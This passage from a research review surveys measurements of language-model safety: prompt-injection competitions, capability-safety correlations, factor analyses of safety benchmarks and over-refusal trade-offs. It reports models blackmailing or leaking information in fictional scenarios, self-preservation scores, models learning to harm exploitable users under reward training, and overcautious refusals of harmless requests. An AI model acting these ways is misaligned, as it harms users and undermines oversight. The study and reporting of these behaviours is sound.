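Uneven effort probably doesn't explain the ranking. Participants could choose which model to attack, but the model names were hidden and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. A follow-up experiment, in which Dziemian and colleagues reused successful attacks on other models, also supports the ranking. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

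The percentages are less informative about real use. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, which made attacks easier than they usually are in practice. But they had only one turn, and a stronger attacker can do much better. On a copy of this competition, OpenAI found that its automated attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. A model's resistance to one set of attacks is only an upper bound on its robustness, as with image classifiers.

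### A correlation that weakened as the collection grew

Researchers rarely add models to check a correlation they have already found, but Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did so in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They began with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured each model's capability by averaging its rescaled scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then compared capability with three kinds of behaviour. Positive correlations mean that more capable models did better or acted more safely.

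| Behaviour | Original models | After adding models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing simulated customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The second row covers how models behave when a scenario gives them an incentive to cause harm but no one is attacking them. Among the original models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions, although o3-mini, one of the most capable, did so in only 1%.

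The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 added models alone, compared with −0.45 among the original 21 on the same scale. This doesn't show that the pattern has disappeared in newer models. The 95% interval for the change in correlation between the original and enlarged collections runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance could account for that whole change. Wang and colleagues also say that their data don't establish a difference between generations. The original correlation is best treated as a feature of those 21 models until a larger collection confirms it.

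The correlation between two safety scores changed even more, from −0.64 among seven models to +0.02 among 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Studies of ten or so models can therefore easily produce a strong correlation by chance.

The third row is the closest to Ren and colleagues' jailbreak tests, but its correlations are positive. The 95% interval for the larger collection runs from +0.03 to +0.60, which is some evidence that more capable models resist jailbreaks better. Both the models and the attacks differed from Ren and colleagues', so the results don't show which caused the change of sign.

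Who built a model seems to matter more. After allowing for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues' table of results for 18 models shows a similar pattern for InjecAgent, a fixed test of indirect prompt injection:

| Models | GPQA score | Injected instructions resisted |
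|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models (Meta) | 30% to 50% | 31% to 35% |
| Six OpenAI models | 40% to 77% | 87% to 94% |

Across all 18 models, the correlation (ρ) between GPQA score and resistance is about 0.3, but within these two groups, models differ greatly in capability and almost not at all in resistance. The resistance figures exclude invalid replies, which made up more than 60% of one model's replies, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the two groups is much too large to dismiss for this reason.

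### Figures from developers

Developers now publish attack success rates in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

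GPT-6 Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models fit a positive correlation between capability and resistance to attack. But OpenAI attributes the improved resistance to adversarial training, in which an automated attacker generates injections and the model learns to resist them while still completing its task. Mądry and colleagues' training for image classifiers uses the same basic idea. Comparing the two models can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of greater capability, because OpenAI changed both.

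Models of the same generation offer a slightly better comparison. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on the same internal test succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three, did slightly worse than the others. This reverses the order in the Claude 4.5 family, so even within a family the more capable model isn't always more resistant to attack.

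Fixed attacks also favour newer models. OpenAI acknowledges this for its collection of jailbreaks, which it built to defeat its earlier models. It has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models resist nearly everything in them. Gray Swan's collection has a similar bias, since its attacks predate GPT-6 Astra. On the benchmark from the 2025 competition, a single attack originally made models break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, gives a success rate of 0.1% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. This could reflect a large real improvement, but measuring it would require new attacks aimed at that model.

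The success rate of attacks on the same model can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

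Safeguards can affect an agent's resistance to attack more than the choice of model does. In a May 2026 test of browser agents without safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, according to VentureBeat. Turning on safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%.

New releases also don't improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, but scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use.

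### Errors that nobody intended

Agents also have to cope with accidental problems such as outdated documents, missing details and badly described tools, which are roughly comparable to fog and blur for image classifiers. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains banking, consulting and legal work, and Toolathlon contains tasks that involve several software applications.

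Every task has 12 faulty versions. The fault is in the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier or the description of the tools. It either removes something needed, adds something irrelevant or makes something wrong. A second language model checked that each task could still be completed, for example by the agent asking for missing information.

Every model did worse with the faults. The average score fell 21.8% on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. Xu and colleagues compared each model's percentage loss with its score on a public index of capability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. In their published figures, ρ is about 0.3 for APEX-Agents and 0.4 for Toolathlon.

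| Model | Capability index | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% | 23.6% |

The two DeepSeek models differ by one point in capability, but one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents and slightly less than the other on Toolathlon. Across all ten models, the robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated (ρ of about 0.05). A developer therefore can't use a model's robustness in office work to predict its robustness with software tools, let alone its resistance to deliberate attack.

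Some of this disagreement may be noise. Each model attempted each version of a task once, and some solved only three or four of the 25 Toolathlon tasks without faults, so one more success or failure changes their percentage loss considerably. Dividing by the original score can also make a weak model look more robust than it is, as it can with image classifiers. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, but its score without faults was only 40.0, the lowest of the ten.

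Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed a faulty version. The model did not mention a possible problem in 27 of them, and it never suggested in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions or information. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer.

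## Whether the safety scores of language models rise together

Evaluators now test language models for dozens of safety properties, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, accepting correction and resisting attack. If the scores rise together, a good result on one test is evidence about untested properties; otherwise, each property needs its own test.

*Factor analysis* is a way to find a few hidden traits, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. A test's *loading* on a factor is the correlation between its scores and that factor. If two tests share only one factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on it.

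Suppose three tests have only caution in common, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7 on it. The correlation between the first two is then 0.72, and their correlations with the third are −0.63 and −0.56. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variation that caution explains, so the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. Adding a fourth test unrelated to caution would lower the average to 49%, even though the models had not changed.

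The percentage therefore depends on which tests someone includes. A high percentage also doesn't mean all the scores rise together, because a negative loading adds as much to it as a positive one of the same size.

### One general factor in 24 models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points this out, the user compares the business to famous companies that lost money early on, then mentions having raised $2 million before. The model passes if it stands by its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

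Petrova and Burden applied principal component analysis, the method behind Ren and colleagues' capability score, to the 37 behaviours. The first component explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. The correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

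| Category | Behaviours | Average loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Not manipulating users | 8 | 0.91 |
| Not scheming | 8 | 0.79 |
| Safety (harmful content, privacy, tools) | 5 | 0.77 |
| Honesty | 8 | 0.69 |
| Robustness | 3 | 0.57 |
| Accepting human control | 5 | 0.55 |

Robustness is one of the two categories least connected to the rest, and its three behaviours differ greatly in how strongly they are tied to the general factor. General resistance to adversarial prompts has a loading of 0.80, so the factor explains 64% of its variation. The factor explains only 24% of the variation in resistance to *prefill attacks*, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and 18% of the variation in following the right instructions when a user contradicts the developer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66, but scored 3.36 on prefill attacks, only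 slightly above the all-model average of 3.17.

Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Petrova and Burden call this a universal weakness, but robustness scores varied by developer. The four OpenAI models averaged 4.43, compared with 3.92 for Anthropic's models and 3.29 for Google's.

Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But their rubric gives a high score to models that support human control, for example by answering that their kill switch should stay in place. A negative loading would therefore mean that models with better general scores support human control slightly less. With 24 models, chance could easily produce a loading this small, so it establishes neither conclusion. Support for the kill switch seems unrelated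 to the other scores.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, got a different result with existing benchmarks. They tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions, then ran the factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every question they kept.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, allows for some questions being harder or more informative than others. For each benchmark, it assumes that

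chance of a safe answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability on the benchmark, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a is 2 and b is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering safely, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance.

This gave each model eight ability scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation in them, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

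| Benchmark | What it contains | How answers are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
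| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Health requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so a model's score on one is a good guide to its score on the other. Both were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a higher score means answering more harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

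Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). However, the truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal, and this may hide a conflict between refusal and truthfulness. AHB, which comes closest to a test of adversarial robustness, had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA alone. In this collection, models that were better at refusing harmful requests written in unusual styles tended to give less truthful answers.

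The number of factors is uncertain. Some statistical criteria support three and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two. The refusal and contextual-harm benchmarks may also fall into separate groups partly because they were scored differently. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while a search for set phrases scored both in the contextual-harm group.

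Phrase searches make systematic mistakes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a refusal rate for GPT-5 mini of 32.8% by phrase search but 20.9% by a judge, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search gave the lower rate, 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%.

### Why the two studies disagree

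Petrova and Burden tested only 24 models, which limited what they could detect. Random numbers for 24 models and 37 behaviours can produce a component that explains 14% of the variation. Their second component explained 7.8%, so they couldn't have told it apart from noise even if it reflected a real trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more than five times as many models, and their third factor added only 8 points.

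The choice of models also affects whether scores rise together. Petrova and Burden chose widely used models from nine developers, some of whom probably put far more work than others into every kind of safety training. They acknowledge that this alone would make many scores rise together. Their general factor also correlated at 0.72 with capability. The models in the other collection range from about a billion weights to about a trillion, and include many versions adapted by outside developers.

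A long scenario may also test several traits at once. To pass the subscription scenario, a model has to notice the losses, report them honestly and resist a persistent user, so its score will partly measure the same traits as other tests of honesty and resistance to pressure. Single questions could separate these traits better, though neither study compared the two formats on the same models.

Using one judge for everything can also create a general factor. If Claude Opus 4.5 is biased towards a model's style, it may raise that model's grades on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden compared its grades on 50 conversations with those of human raters and found a correlation of 0.84. Judge models from OpenAI and Google also ranked answers in a broadly similar order. These checks make simple favouritism towards Claude models unlikely, but they can't rule out a general impression that all the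 judges share. Claude Opus 4.5 and the human raters also rarely marked the same faults, as we'd expect if overall impressions influenced the grades.

None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so overcaution does little to lower a model's scores. Adding such a test wouldn't by itself create a second factor, because the test could load negatively on the first, as OR-Bench-Hard does on refusal strictness. But it would show that a high general score can come with more refusals of harmless requests.

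The number of factors depends partly on the questions, with narrower sets producing fewer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed a single benchmark of harmful requests and found one dominant factor across different kinds of harm. A general factor helps predict behaviours like those tested, in models like those sampled, but it is little help for predictions about prefill attacks, even in Petrova and Burden's data.

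The same problem affects overall safety scores. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, so the scores partly cancel out in a plain average, and a model can gain on two of the three by refusing more requests of every kind. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anywhere from completely unreliable to highly reliable.

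### The same answers under different scorers

A benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a way of scoring the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They collected answers from 13 open models to the prompts of five benchmarks of harmful requests, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers.

The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. The answers are the same in every row.

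| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Answers scored as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial violation of a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A model's share of unsafe answers typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. But the table alone shows that percentages from two benchmarks can't be compared without knowing how each was scored.

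Changing the scorer or the prompts affected the order of the models much more in the middle of the ranking than at the extremes. Gemma-2-9B always ranked among the three safest, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Benchmarks are therefore more reliable for identifying a very unsafe model than for ranking two ordinary ones.

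Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, privacy rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms, so a model's privacy ranking predicts its other rankings on that benchmark better than its privacy ranking on another one.

With 13 models the correlations are imprecise, but the gap between fraud and privacy is large. The answers on which the scorers disagreed suggest that the gap arose because some scorers penalised any real explanation of how a data breach exposes private information, while others objected only to instructions that someone could follow.

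### Tests of the same concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because they could hardly separate the models and four because they depended too much on answer format.

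Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models in a similar order, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. A concept such as bias may cover several things that vary independently, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

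Bias is the clearest example. Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. How models ranked therefore depended more on a benchmark's design than on whether it tested gender or racial bias.

Desai and colleagues also report that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does. This part of the evidence is less clear, because it covers only benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Language models scored nearly all the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so format and concept largely coincide. The difference they attribute to format could partly be the difference between refusal and capability.

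These results make it less surprising that the eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split into groups. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests, and those five fell into three groups. An evaluator needs evidence that two refusal tests agree before using the score on one to predict the score on the other.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model *over-refuses* when it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. This resembles the loss of accuracy in robust image classifiers, because in both cases protecting a model against one kind of failure can cause it to make mistakes on ordinary inputs.

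We can picture a model as giving each request a suspicion score and refusing those that score above a threshold. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group.

| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |

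Lowering the threshold makes the model safer but less useful. A model that better separates harmful from harmless requests can be both safer and more useful. If harmful requests had a mean of 3 instead, a threshold of 1.5 would refuse 93% of them and only 7% of harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the separation and the threshold individually, which is more informative than a refusal rate alone.

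Experiments on individual models show the trade-off directly. Researchers can make a model refuse more often by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers as it runs. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), stronger steering raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the gap between the two was widest at medium strength. Similarly, the gap in the threshold model is 68 points at a threshold of 1 and smaller at lower and higher thresholds.

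*OPIUM* (2026) shows that the trade-off is not strict. Ordinary steering reduced a small Qwen model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also reduced its rate of full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. A method designed for both goals raised full answers to 61.3%, with harmful compliance at 27.5%. Both results were slightly better than without steering, but most of the safety gain from ordinary steering was lost. On a Llama model, the two-goal method recovered only 2 percentage points of full answers.

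### Over-refusal across models

Across models, the correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones depends on whether the models differ more in their thresholds for refusing or in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation between accuracy and robustness similarly depends on which classifiers are compared. Studies therefore disagree about the size of the correlation for language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a strong trade-off. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42, with −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for newer ones. Newer models may separate requests better, but each group has fewer than 30 models, so the difference could be chance.

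*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no relationship (r = −0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 models. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and several models complied with almost no harmful requests. Even with such a small sample, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between this correlation and one of −0.67. The choice of models and requests probably explains much of it.

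Better safety scores can also correlate strongly with refusing harmless requests even when such refusals are rare. *TenetBench* (2026) contains requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Models that did better on the conflicting requests refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.745. But Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests and only 7 of the 279 harmless ones, and no model refused more than 8 harmless ones. Developers therefore need the refusal rates as well as the correlation to judge whether the refusals of harmless requests matter.

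How often a model refuses harmless requests depends on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, the models refused no more than 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older over-refusal benchmark, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. A low score on XSTest therefore no longer shows that a model rarely refuses harmless requests.

### Where the comparison with accuracy fails

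A model's robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy, but its score for refusing harmful requests isn't limited by its score for answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests and zero on harmless ones.

Over-refusal also occurs without an attacker. The table of thresholds describes two kinds of mistake on unaltered requests, so it resembles the balance between an easy and a hard class more than a loss of robustness. The parallel with robustness is closer when someone uses a jailbreak to make a harmful request look innocent. Suppose this lowers the suspicion scores of harmful requests by 1. At a threshold of 1, the model now refuses 50% of them instead of 84%. A developer can restore the 84% by lowering the threshold to 0, but the model will then refuse half of all harmless requests. As in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed data set, the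 trade-off arises because the attack makes one kind of input resemble the other.

This calculation assumes that the developer can only move the refusal threshold. Training on jailbreaks might instead teach the model to recognise disguised requests, with a much smaller increase in refusals of harmless ones. The correlations for refusal can't show how large that increase would be, because most of the tests behind them contain no attack designed for the model being tested.

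The correct answer is also harder to define than it is for a photograph of a cat, because reasonable people disagree about whether a model should explain how data breaches work. Some refusals that one benchmark counts as over-refusal may count as proper caution on another.

Finally, some refusals come from a separate filter that a developer puts in front of the model. The image classifiers in the earlier comparisons had no equivalent. On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused 73.7% of the measured over-refusal. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) attributes the perfect safety scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 entirely to such filters. A score obtained this way doesn't show how the model would behave in a product without the filter.

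### From a safety score to later behaviour

Petrova and Burden suggest that training a model for one good behaviour may improve others, since the scores rise together. They compared finished models, so their data can't show this. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) comes closer to testing it. It used prompts, examples and further training to push each of three base models towards particular traits, and analysed 73 to 89 altered versions of each. The effects on the various traits fell into three groups, which were similar in all three base models. Training for one trait may therefore also affect related traits, but the results show no sign that a single factor governs them all.

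Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, asked whether existing safety scores predict how a model changes when further training rewards the wrong behaviour. They trained 11 small models as chatbots and rewarded them for satisfying simulated users. Half the users were easy to exploit, because they preferred replies that encouraged a harmful habit or echoed their political views. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

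The table gives the rank correlation between a model's earlier safety score and this harmful behaviour. A negative number means models with safer scores tended to do less harm.

| Earlier safety score | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not echoing the user's opinions | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Not discriminating (DiscrimEval) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |

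Resistance to jailbreaks did not usefully predict harm in any of the three settings, though 11 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The discrimination score was associated with less harm in one setting and more in another. The only strong result was that models that had avoided echoing users' opinions did less harm when giving general advice, but this did not hold for the therapy chatbot. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this result to the advice setting rewarding a very similar behaviour, since the models had to infer from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval.

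The models' behaviour before training also did little to predict the harm they did afterwards. Before the therapy training, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights each showed no measurable difference in how harmfully they treated the two kinds of user. By the end, the 4-billion model treated the exploitable users worse than the two smallest Qwen models did, while the 7- and 14-billion models did much less harm.
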